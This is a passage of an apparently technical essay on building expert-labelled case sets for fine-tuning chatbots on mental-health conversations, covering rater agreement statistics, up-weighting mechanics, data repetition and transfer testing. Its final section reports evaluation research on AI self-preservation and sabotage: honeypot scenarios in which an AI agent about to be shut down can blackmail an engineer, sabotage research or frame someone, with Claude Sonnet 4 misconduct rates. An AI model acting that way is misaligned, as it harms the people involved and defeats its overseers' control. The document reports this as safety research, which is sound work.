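The clinicians' comparison is the most independent of the three measures. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in far more than their training on sensitive conversations, so it can't show what the curated examples contributed. The estimates from live traffic are a closer comparison because they cover two versions of GPT-5, but OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones at the same time. The last of these changes the mix of conversations each model receives.

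The automated scores rely on the same taxonomies that guided the training, so a model that learned a mistake in them would score higher for it. OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to draw out bad responses. If it chose them partly because the earlier model had failed on them, chance may explain some of the improvement. To isolate the experts' contribution, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one model, one with the experts' examples and one without, and have clinicians rate both without knowing which was which.

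OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, deals with risk that builds up gradually. It describes safety summaries, which are short notes that carry relevant facts from earlier conversations into later ones. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases about harming others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also gives no new figure for how often experts agree.

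The update shows that a label can depend on how much of the history the expert sees. The evasive reply looks mild on its own, but worse to someone who has read two months of nightly conversations. An expert who sees only the last message may grade the reply differently without disagreeing with one who has read the conversations.

### What percentage agreement hides

In the October 2025 work, clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Part of that agreement would occur by chance, especially if the clinicians called most responses good. Cohen's kappa discounts it:

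$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If both raters call a fraction q of the responses bad, then p<sub>e</sub> = q² + (1 − q)². The table applies 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, to 100 responses.

| | Each rater calls 50 bad | Each rater calls 20 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both say bad | 37 | 7 |
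| Both say good | 37 | 67 |
| They disagree | 26 | 26 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The first row matters most to a team collecting failure examples. In the right-hand column, one expert marks 20 responses as failures and the other confirms only 7, so a team relying on the first expert alone would collect 13 examples that the second would reject. In the left-hand column, the second expert would reject 13 out of 50. OpenAI doesn't report what share of responses its clinicians called bad, so its percentage could describe either column.

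*MHSafeEval* (2026) gives a real example of the gap. Two experts judged whether a simulated counsellor's replies in 100 dialogues were harmful, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a language model's. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. The model caught more than 90% of the replies the experts called harmful, so many of its mistakes must have been harmless replies it flagged. Training on such labels would push a model to be too cautious.

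A few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when one label is rare. A team should therefore publish the full counts, as in the table above, so readers can see which label the experts disagree on.

### When experts hold different standards

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found a strong pattern in experts' disagreements, whereas careless labelling would produce little pattern. After a 90-minute session to practise together, three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented mental health messages from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, boundaries and likelihood of harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and by convention anything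 below 0.40 is poor.

One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 on boundaries, explaining in an interview that a response deserved a high score only if it reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In the good reply to the medication case, the AI tells the man that it knows only what he has typed and refers him to his doctor, but it never says that it is an AI, so the reply would meet the second psychiatrist's standard but not the first's.

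The psychiatrists would probably disagree about the evasive reply too. The one who accepted a referral as enough also put avoiding direct harm first, and tended to pass responses that weren't actively harmful. The third psychiatrist cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and the evasive reply offers no next step.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects, but the difference was modest. On a five-point scale, the average deviation between raters was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for those about ADHD. The measure of agreement also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. One expert could always grade a point lower than the other, yet both would prefer the same response in every pair, and preference training needs only those preferences. The researchers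 didn't ask raters to compare responses, and three raters are too few to represent psychiatry.

Other work finds much better agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports a reliability of about 0.77 among clinicians for VERA-MH. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional support responses and reached a kappa of 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing. These kappas are uncertain because there were so few responses, but the medication case depends largely on endorsement, the factor on which the experts agreed least.

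Specific written criteria can help people agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialist raters using these criteria reached substantial agreement. This shows that the criteria are clear, though clear criteria can still be wrong.

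Physicians reviewing HealthBench responses still disagree when the criteria are specific. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, and 77% of all judgements were "met". If every case is treated as having two graders, these figures give a kappa of about 0.36.

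Very little of the variation in the labels came from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or unexplained. A rater's general strictness may matter less for yes-or-no questions about specific content than for a five-point scale for boundaries.

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses but disagreed more about borderline ones. Part of this pattern arose because the researchers measured quality from the same labels, but a weaker version remained after they corrected for that. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They were no higher than usual when medicine had no settled answer.

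Adding the missing facts to a case could therefore make its label more reliable, although missing facts explain only about 3% of the variation. If a case is meant to teach the model to ask for those facts, the team can leave them out and have experts judge whether the response asked the right question. This will be hard because criteria about seeking context produced the most disagreement in HealthBench, at 30%.

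### Cases before principles

If psychiatrists can't agree on what good boundaries are, a team might do better to ask them only what the assistant should have told this man. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) examines this idea by comparing AI alignment with theories of how judges decide. Constitutional AI, in which developers write general principles and a model judges responses by them, resembles the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret past decisions in light of principles such as justice and fairness. Alignment by cases, as in the Case Repositories project, is closer to Cass Sunstein's argument that lawyers mostly reason by analogy from one decided case to the next.

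Sunstein's main argument for starting with cases is that people can agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. He calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Two psychiatrists may approve the same reply sending the man to his doctor, one because a relapse is dangerous and the other because the man can't choose freely without facts he lacks. If they first had to agree on how safety ranks against autonomy, they might never get to the reply.

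Caputo adds that general principles leave much open to the model's interpretation. An instruction to do what is good for humanity gets its meaning from whatever the training data associates with those words, and developers can't easily predict how the model will apply it. Decided cases make the meaning of those words more definite.

But Sunstein accepts that any two cases are alike in endless ways, so an analogy needs a standard for which likenesses matter, and the cases don't contain one. H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, gives the example of a father who takes off his hat in church to teach his son. The boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. Similarly, a model trained on the medication case can't tell from that case alone which parts of it to copy.

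Precedents can also conflict. Courts have ways to deal with this, such as appeals and written reasons for departing from an earlier decision, but fine-tuning has no equivalent. If two experts give opposite verdicts on similar cases, both enter the training data, and the model will tend to follow the verdict with more examples or more weight.

Someone also has to choose who judges the cases. In the Case Repositories workshops, lawyers decided which facts could change an answer, and Caputo objects that this excludes everyone else's view of what matters. He suggests that members of the public choose principles, that a model generate cases to test them, and that people then decide whether each result fits the principle. When people who started from different principles choose the same answer, the model can use that answer as a fixed point to reason from. Caputo has since begun working with the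 Case Repositories team, so he is no longer an outside critic.

His proposal suits questions of value better than questions of fact. The public has as much right as psychiatrists to say how far a chatbot should respect a person's choices. But the public is less likely to know what happens when someone suddenly stops taking a mood stabiliser, and a popular but mistaken answer would make a dangerous training example.

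Experiments with medical models support combining the two forms. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training models with physician-edited criteria for individual questions worked better than training them with the machine-drafted versions. The researchers also distilled general principles from the edited criteria and used them to generate new criteria for the same 7,034 questions. These new criteria worked about as well as the edited ones. *Health-SCORE* (2026) likewise reports that reusable general criteria were competitive with criteria people had written for each case, at much lower cost.

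The ClinAlign result supports having experts judge particular cases first, because the principles came from their edits. It also suggests that a team needn't keep those judgements as individual cases. But part of the evidence is performance on HealthBench, which scores responses by written criteria and so may favour models trained with such criteria.

### Discard, average or preserve

A team has to decide what to do with cases its experts disagree on. The simplest option is to discard them. In the earlier example, where each rater calls 20 of 100 responses bad, discarding the 26 disputed responses leaves 74, of which 7 are failures, so the share of failures drops from 20% to about 9%. Discarding disputed cases would also remove many borderline responses, such as the evasive reply, and leave the ones that are easiest to judge.

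Averaging experts' ratings tends to cancel out random mistakes, but it works badly when the experts hold opposed standards. In 163 of the 170 cases where one psychiatrist gave 4 for boundaries, the strictest psychiatrist gave 2. The average, 3, matches neither psychiatrist's standard, which is why Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice. For example, frequent reminders that the user is talking to an AI may reduce over-reliance but may also drive away people who have no other support, and an average hides that trade-off.

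The experts could instead discuss each disputed case until they agree. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would help, because it might produce conformity rather than independent judgement. Their evidence comes only from one 90-minute session before the rating began, so they haven't shown that longer discussion fails. Discussion seems most promising where one expert has noticed a fact that the other missed.

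Preserving disagreement means keeping every expert's label. A reward model can use the proportions directly. In the standard version, if a fraction p of experts prefers response A to response B, the gap between their scores should be

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If three out of four experts prefer A, the gap between the two scores is about 1.1, and if they split evenly it is zero. If they all prefer A, no finite gap is large enough, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it. Contested pairs therefore influence the model less, without anyone having to remove them.

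But the proportions don't record why the experts disagreed, and a model trained on them still learns one compromise. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start, so the team can keep their different standards separate. The developer of a tool for a crisis hotline could then favour the experts whose approach suits that setting. The developer of a general chatbot would find this harder, because the next user might be in crisis or only curious.

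They also recommend measuring agreement on each factor before deciding how to combine the ratings. The three psychiatrists might disagree about whether the reply to the man should mention that it comes from an AI, but all agree that it shouldn't tell him to stop his tablets. The team could then train on the agreed criterion and leave out the disputed one. It needs to do this before setting any weights, because up-weighting the whole case would strengthen one expert's disputed preference as much as the judgement they all share.

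## What up-weighting does to training

After experts label the cases, the team has to decide how much each one should count in training. Developers use "up-weighting" for several ways of making cases count more, and these can produce different models even when they give a case set the same nominal influence.

### Four operations with one name

Suppose a team has 500 cases and 49,500 ordinary examples, and wants each case to count ten times in every epoch, which is one pass through the training data.

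| Operation | What happens to each case | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the loss | It appears once per epoch, and its loss counts ten times | 9.2% |
| Sampling more often | It appears about ten times per epoch, mixed in with the ordinary examples | 9.2% |
| Repeating for more epochs | It appears ten times in a separate stage that contains only cases | 9.2% overall, 100% during that stage |
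| Placing last | It appears once, after all the ordinary examples | 1% overall, 100% at the end |

Running more epochs over the whole mixture leaves the cases' share at 1%, although the model sees each case more often. Placing the cases last doesn't add weight either, but it means no later examples can pull the model back. However, many training schedules shrink the updates towards the end, so the last examples may move the model least.

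Multiplying the loss changes the quantity that training lowers. With n cases, N other examples, a weight w on each case and a loss ℓ for each example, the weighted loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{w\sum_{i \in \text{cases}} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{j \in \text{others}} \ell_j(\theta)}{wn + N}$$

The training share of the case set follows directly:

$$\text{share} = \frac{wn}{wn + N}$$

A larger share makes training depend on fewer examples. The effective sample size measures this dependence:

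$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

| Weight on each of the 500 cases | Training share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50,000 |
| 10 | 9.2% | about 29,900 |
| 50 | 33.6% | about 4,300 |

At weight 50, the average loss over all 50,000 examples is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 4,300. This calculation assumes that the examples are independent. Ten variants of one seed case are not independent, so a set with many variants has a lower effective size than the calculation gives.

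A few cases at a high weight can make up the same share of training as many cases at a low weight, but they reduce the effective sample size much more. At OpenAI's estimated rate for heightened emotional attachment, 0.03%, the 50,000 examples would include only 15 cases. Giving them a tenth of training would require a weight of about 370 and cut the effective sample size to about 1,500. With 500 cases, the same share requires a weight of 11 and leaves an effective sample size of 27,500.

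The formula for the share counts examples, but much training code averages the loss over tokens. If the expert responses are twice as long as ordinary ones, 500 cases with no extra weight already make up about 2% of the tokens.

### Same share, different updates

Multiplying the loss on the curated cases by 50 moves the model in the same direction, on average, as sampling them 50 times as often. The individual updates differ because developers compute each one from a small batch of examples. With loss weighting and batches of 64, about 53% of batches contain no cases, and a single case in a batch counts for almost as much as the other 63 examples together. Sampling the cases 50 times as often puts about 21 of them in a typical batch, so their influence varies less from one update to the next.

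Some training code also divides the loss in each batch by the total weight in that batch. This would cut the real share of the cases here from 33.6% to about 24%, because batches that contain cases have a higher total weight and are therefore scaled down more.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, can weaken loss weighting further. (A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss.) Adam, a common optimizer, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Take an idealised parameter that only the cases affect, and train on one example at a time. If a fraction p of examples are cases, each with gradient g and weight w, the average gradient is pwg and the root mean square is √p·wg. The typical step is then proportional to

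$$\frac{p\,w\,g}{\sqrt{p}\,w\,g} = \sqrt{p}$$

Adam scales each parameter's update by the ratio of its average gradient to its root-mean-square gradient. If only the cases affect a parameter, and each gives it the same gradient, up-weighting them multiplies both quantities equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. When 1% of training steps use a case, the ratio is 0.1 whether the weight is 1 or 50, while sampling cases a third of the time raises it to about 0.58. Ordinary examples also affect most real parameters, so the weight still has some effect, but a nominal weight of 50 can act like a much smaller one. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, further reduces the weight's effect because it shrinks the gradients of batches with heavily weighted cases most.

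With repeated sampling, training also recomputes the loss each time a case appears, so the updates get smaller as the model learns the case. A single update with a weight of 50 doesn't adjust for this learning, so it can overshoot. But 50 appearances make it easier for the model to memorise the exact wording of the expert's response.

How much these effects matter depends on the batch size, the optimizer and the learning rate. A team that reports only "weight 10" leaves out much of what others need to repeat the experiment.

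### When the effect of weights fades

Early evidence suggested that weights might hardly matter after long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, using weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights changed how often the classifiers answered "dog". After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the weights and the answers.

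On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same answer. Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The comparison slightly understates the effect of the weights, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, which removes some of the random variation.

Example weights matter when reducing a model's errors on some examples increases its errors on others. A model large enough to classify every training example correctly doesn't face this tradeoff, but training can still lower its cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, by making it more confident. In simple linear models, the boundary between the classes then comes to depend on the positions of the nearest examples, regardless of their weights.

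Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained how the effect of weights fades. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the fading to the loss function rather than the size of the model. They showed that losses that shrink more slowly as confidence grows restore the effect. Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy and DPO uses a closely related loss, so the effect of up-weighting a case set could fade in the same way.

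Fine-tuning usually stops long before that point. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. Developers normally train it on such a task for three or four epochs, or passes through the data, but the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. That number may not apply elsewhere, since Byrd and Lipton used a simpler optimizer than usual. Still, the weights probably matter in a model trained for three epochs, though they may not after a hundred.

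Byrd and Lipton did see a lasting effect when they removed some of the images of one animal. The classifier favoured the other animal, and loss weights failed to correct the imbalance. This is better evidence for collecting more cases than for replacing loss weights with more frequent sampling. Sampling a case more often adds no new examples, and the linear theory predicts that its effect fades just as the effect of weights does.

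### How many times to repeat a case

Fine-tuning can benefit from far more repetition than the usual few epochs. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy on two competition mathematics benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark.

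| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The researchers chose each model's learning rate using the single-epoch run, which if anything should have favoured that run. For Olmo3-7B, the gains level off at around 32 to 64 epochs. The Qwen models peak earlier and then decline, so more repetition helps only up to a point that differs between models.

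Kopiczko and colleagues suggest tracking how often the model's top prediction matches the next token in the training responses. The two Qwen models did best when this figure reached 96% to 98%, and Olmo3-7B had made nearly all of its gains by 98%. The figure is easy to track because it needs no separate test, but it shows only that the model has memorised its examples, not whether it learned the intended behaviour from them.

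One reason not to apply these gains directly to a case set is that much of the improvement came from learning to finish responses. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses within the length limit after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished solution usually gets no credit. A model responding to a case like that of the man with the tablets can already end its replies, so this part of the gain may not carry over.

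The other reason is that training on wrong solutions worked about as well as training on right ones. After 16 epochs on solutions with incorrect final answers, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on one of the mathematics tests, compared with 37.3% after training on correct solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems. Whatever the explanation, the model was learning a way of working, and it hardly mattered whether each answer was correct. A team building a case set, however, wants the model to learn the verdict on each case.

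In another of their experiments, the effect of more training did depend on the quality of the source. With solutions written by a small, weak model, quadrupling the number of updates lowered the best pass rate, the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts, from 54.0% to 49.5%. With a stronger model's solutions, the same increase raised the rate from 55.0% to 66.6%.

A case set normally trains alongside other data. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied repetition in mixtures, with more than 2,000 training runs on small models that started from nothing. In the main experiments they mixed a limited amount of German text with plentiful English text. The number of times the model sees each piece of the scarce text is

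$$r = \frac{h \cdot D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

Here h is the share of the scarce text, D<sub>total</sub> is the total amount of training and D<sub>target</sub> is the amount of scarce text available. The formula also applies to cases. If each case in the 500-case mixture is sampled ten times per epoch, the model is trained on each case 30 times over three epochs, even though cases make up only 9.2% of the mixture.

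The best value of r reached 15 to 20, well above the limit of about four that developers often use when they repeat all their data. The fresh English text seems to delay overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. The share alone did not predict when overfitting began, as r did, because a share that was harmless with a large German collection was harmful with a small one. Larger models overfitted after fewer repeats but still reached better results before then.

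Sedova and colleagues also model how repeats lose value. If repetition is worth less each time, the scarce text counts as

$$D_T = D_{\text{target}}\left(1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right)$$

where r<sub>1</sub> is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. If r<sub>1</sub> were 10, repeating 500 cases ten times would be worth about 3,500 fresh cases, and repeating them 50 times would be worth about 5,500. The training share would rise from 9.2% to 33.6% while the useful content grew by little more than half. The formula only levels off, whereas in the experiments the loss on new German text eventually rose.

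They then tested whether it was better to repeat an excellent set or to use a larger, slightly worse one. They ranked web documents with an automatic quality filter and compared different cut-offs. By the end of training, a set drawn from the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1% (lower is better). The larger set did better even though the test text was the material that the filter was trained to recognise as good, which should have favoured the top 1%.

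For a case set, this supports adding cases of slightly lower quality before repeating the best ones many more times. It doesn't support accepting worse labels, because a case just below the quality cut-off may have the opposite verdict, while a web page just below it is only a little less well written.

The two studies' findings on repetition seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Sedova and colleagues measure how well a model predicts new text. Kopiczko and colleagues count correct answers, and in their experiments the models got worse at predicting held-back solutions while their answers improved. By Sedova and colleagues' measure, the best of these models would have looked badly overfitted. Kopiczko and colleagues also used models that had finished pretraining and may only have needed to bring out abilities they already had, while Sedova and colleagues' small models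 were still learning German.

The two studies conflict on model size. The smaller Qwen model memorised its examples faster than the larger one, but the larger models overfitted sooner in the mixtures. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each model, which may account for part of the difference. A team can't safely copy the number of repeats from either study, and should judge its own model by the responses the model writes to held-out cases.

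### Why small trials recommend too much weight

A team choosing a training share will probably run small trials first, and these can make a large share look much safer than it is. At weight 50, the full training run in the example contains 74,500 examples, and each case appears 50 times. In a trial a tenth as long, with the same share and all 500 cases, each case appears only five times, so the trial can't reveal any harm from the other 45 appearances.

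Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured this error in pretraining. They mixed a small collection of good Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the best proportion. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the share of web text that looked best in a trial with about a sixteenth of the full training was 85 percentage points away from the share that was best for the full training.

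They address this by shrinking the scarce source in proportion to the trial. When they used a sixteenth of the Wikipedia articles, each article repeated as often as it would in the full run, and the error fell to 0.10. In the example, the team would use 50 of the 500 cases in its short trial, so that each still appeared 50 times.

The remedy doesn't always help. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, it increased the error of a single trial from 0.25 to 0.55. Trials without the remedy can also work well if there are enough of them. Fitting a trend through four such trials of increasing length reduced the largest model's error to 0.014, but together they used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

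A random tenth of a case set may leave out a whole failure mode, a problem that Wikipedia articles don't have. The team should therefore draw the same fraction of cases from each failure mode. Zhou and colleagues chose the best mixture by testing only on text like the scarce source. A team that did the same would learn which share works best for its cases, but not how that share affects the model's handling of ordinary requests.

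### Easy examples or hard ones

So far every case has had the same weight. A team can also weight each case individually, but researchers disagree about which examples should get more weight. Case sets favour hard examples almost by definition.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, argue for the opposite. They want to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities as it learns a new task. Before fine-tuning starts, they compute the model's loss on every example and set the weight to

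$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\tau}\right)$$

with τ equal to the median loss. An example with no loss gets a weight of 1, a median example gets 0.37 and an example with three times the median loss gets 0.05. The weights stay fixed throughout training. Examples that the model already finds likely dominate, which keeps it close to where it began.

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on 395,000 mathematics examples. The table shows the models' accuracy on mathematics, the target, and on two abilities they were meant to keep.

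| Model and training | Mathematics | Programming | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before fine-tuning | 24.5% | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, equal weights | 63.4% | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, easy examples up-weighted | 62.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before fine-tuning | 26.0% | 38.0% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, equal weights | 67.0% | 17.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, easy examples up-weighted | 65.6% | 36.0% | 51.9% |

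Llama lost more than half of its programming score when all examples were weighted equally. Giving easy examples more weight preserved nearly all of that score but lowered the mathematics score by about 1.4 points. These results are also evidence that example weights can matter in language models, because changing them on the same examples changed what the models retained.

The rule would work against a case set, however, because the examples that could correct a failure would have the least influence. Suppose the model strongly tends to endorse the man's plan to stop his tablets, so that the psychiatrist's good reply has three times the median loss. The rule would give that reply about a seventh of the weight of a median example, which would undo most of a tenfold up-weighting.

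Penalizing the model for moving its parameters far from their starting values can also limit forgetting. Sanyal and colleagues tried this while weighting all examples equally. Averaged over all their tests, Gemma scored 49.2% and Llama 52.3% with the penalty, compared with 50.0% and 52.9% with the easy-example rule. The penalty therefore gave most of the protection without reducing the weight of hard examples.

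In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training more on hard examples, because ordinary training learns simple patterns first and neglects complex ones. To find the neglected examples, they briefly train a smaller model, track its loss on each example and split the examples into two groups. They then sample more from the higher-loss group. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose by up to 18% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to 59%.

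The two results are compatible, because Gangavarapu and colleagues aim to improve the new task while Sanyal and colleagues aim to protect the old ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, put both aims into one formula. Without a further term for diversity, the weight is

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{-\lambda\,\ell_i^{\text{before}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i^{\text{now}}}{\tau}\right)$$

When λ is 1, this is the easy-example rule, and when λ is 0, the weight goes to the examples the model currently predicts worst. Liu and colleagues usually lower λ from 1 to 0 during training, so that training first preserves what the model has already learned and then focuses on what it hasn't. They report better overall results than the methods they compared it with, on both image and language models.

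The diversity term gives extra weight to examples unlike the rest of the data, which could help with a case set that has many written variants.

All three methods measure difficulty by loss, which depends only on the model's probability for the exact words, whereas experts call a case hard when it is difficult to judge, as the medication case is. A standard referral to a doctor can have a low loss even in a case that divides psychiatrists, and a clumsy sentence or a mistaken label can have a high one. Favouring high-loss examples is especially risky late in training, because the examples that the model still hasn't learned will increasingly be those whose labels contradict the rest.

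Loss is therefore more useful for choosing which cases to send back to an expert than for setting their weights. A team could set its case set's share of training based on how much harm the failures do, and apply the easy-example rule only to the ordinary examples. This should protect somewhat against forgetting without lowering the weight of the psychiatrist's reply. None of these experiments tested that combination.

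## Whether lessons transfer and last

The fourth premise is that the lesson carries over to situations outside the case set and survives later training. A model trained with heavy weight on the psychiatrist's reply may learn only how to answer the one man in that case. Testing for transfer requires deciding how different a new situation has to be, and studies that report "generalization" differ widely on this.

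### Four distances

| Distance | What changes | Example based on the medication case |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Only the phrasing | The man writes, "You get me better than my doctor. Tell me I'm right to come off these." |
| New case of the same kind | The person and the facts | A woman with diabetes asks the assistant to confirm that she can stop her insulin |
| New kind of failure | The mistake the model might make | The man asks for a study to show his doctor, and the assistant invents one |
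| New setting | What the assistant can do | The assistant has access to his pharmacy account, and he tells it to cancel his repeat prescription |

Success with new wording shows little more than that the model hasn't memorised one exact message. Most case sets are built for the second distance, since no team can collect a case for every drug and every patient. The third requires broader transfer. The psychiatrist's verdict doesn't mention invented studies, so a model that stopped inventing them would have learned a more general concern for honesty or for the man's welfare.

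In a new setting, a model can still give the right advice but take the wrong action. If a man asks an assistant to cancel his prescription, it might warn him about stopping the medication suddenly, suggest that he call his doctor, and then cancel the prescription because he told it to. A case set made only of chats contains no examples of a model choosing not to use a tool.

### How many independent cases a test contains

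Suppose a team starts with 33 seed cases, the number in the Case Repositories project, writes ten variants of each, and randomly holds out a fifth of the 330 variants for testing. For each test item, on average about seven of the nine other variants of the same seed are in the training data. The score then mostly measures transfer to new wording, although it looks like a score on new cases.

The team can fix this by splitting the cases by seed, so that all variants of a seed fall on the same side of the split. It has to hold out a whole failure mode to test transfer at the third distance, and a whole setting to test it at the fourth.

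Variants also inflate the apparent size of a test. With k seeds, m variants of each and a within-seed correlation ρ, the test carries as much information as this number of independent items:

$$n_{\text{info}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation is 0 if the result on one variant doesn't help predict the results on the others, and 1 if the model always passes or fails all the variants of a seed together. Assuming a correlation of 0.3, the 330 items are equivalent to 330 / 3.7, or about 89, independent items. Writing more variants of the same 33 seeds would add little, because the equivalent number can't exceed 33 / 0.3, or 110. If the team keeps seven seeds for testing and trains on the rest, its 70 test items are equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

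The number a team needs depends on the change it hopes to see. To compare a failure rate p<sub>1</sub> before training with p<sub>2</sub> after it, each model has to answer about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent prompts. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a change when nothing changed to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

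| Failure rate before and after | Independent prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | about 1,140 |
| 4% to 0% | about 190 |
| 22% to 15% | about 480 |
| 22% to 3% | about 44 |

The 330 variants therefore couldn't reliably show that training had eliminated a failure with a 4% rate, let alone halved it. With ten variants per seed, detecting the halving would take about 420 seeds. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If the new model never fails where the old one succeeded, about 390 prompts are enough, but a team can't count on that.

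A team can also choose harder prompts, on which the old model fails more often, so that a given proportional improvement is easier to detect. The measured failure rate then no longer estimates how often the model fails in ordinary use.

### Where the faith in small sets comes from

Two papers did most to spread the belief that a small, careful set is enough for fine-tuning. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison's PALMS project fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 carefully written answers to questions about sensitive subjects. Human raters found that the fine-tuned models' answers fitted the intended values better, and the largest models improved most. In 2023, LIMA trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 curated prompts and responses, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. LIMA's explanation was that a model learns almost all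 its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

PALMS tested its models on the same broad subjects as its examples, and LIMA mostly measured general helpfulness. Neither result shows that a thousand good answers will teach a model to resist a user who wants approval, or to behave well when it has tools. Work from 2026 still finds that small sets can have large effects, but adds that correct answers alone may teach very little and that a model may not apply lessons from a single source elsewhere.

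### Teaching Claude Why

The first qualification comes from Kutasov and colleagues, whose main finding was the first reason given to doubt that models learn the intended lesson. They test models with *honeypots*, fictional situations in which an AI agent with a strong goal comes across an unethical way to achieve it. In the best-known one, an AI about to be shut down finds evidence that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him. The other two tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

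These failures were a problem of transfer. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training for harmless behaviour used ordinary chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it didn't carry over to an agent acting on its own. The effect of the training also seems to have depended partly on the character the model was playing. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

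| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misconduct, average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
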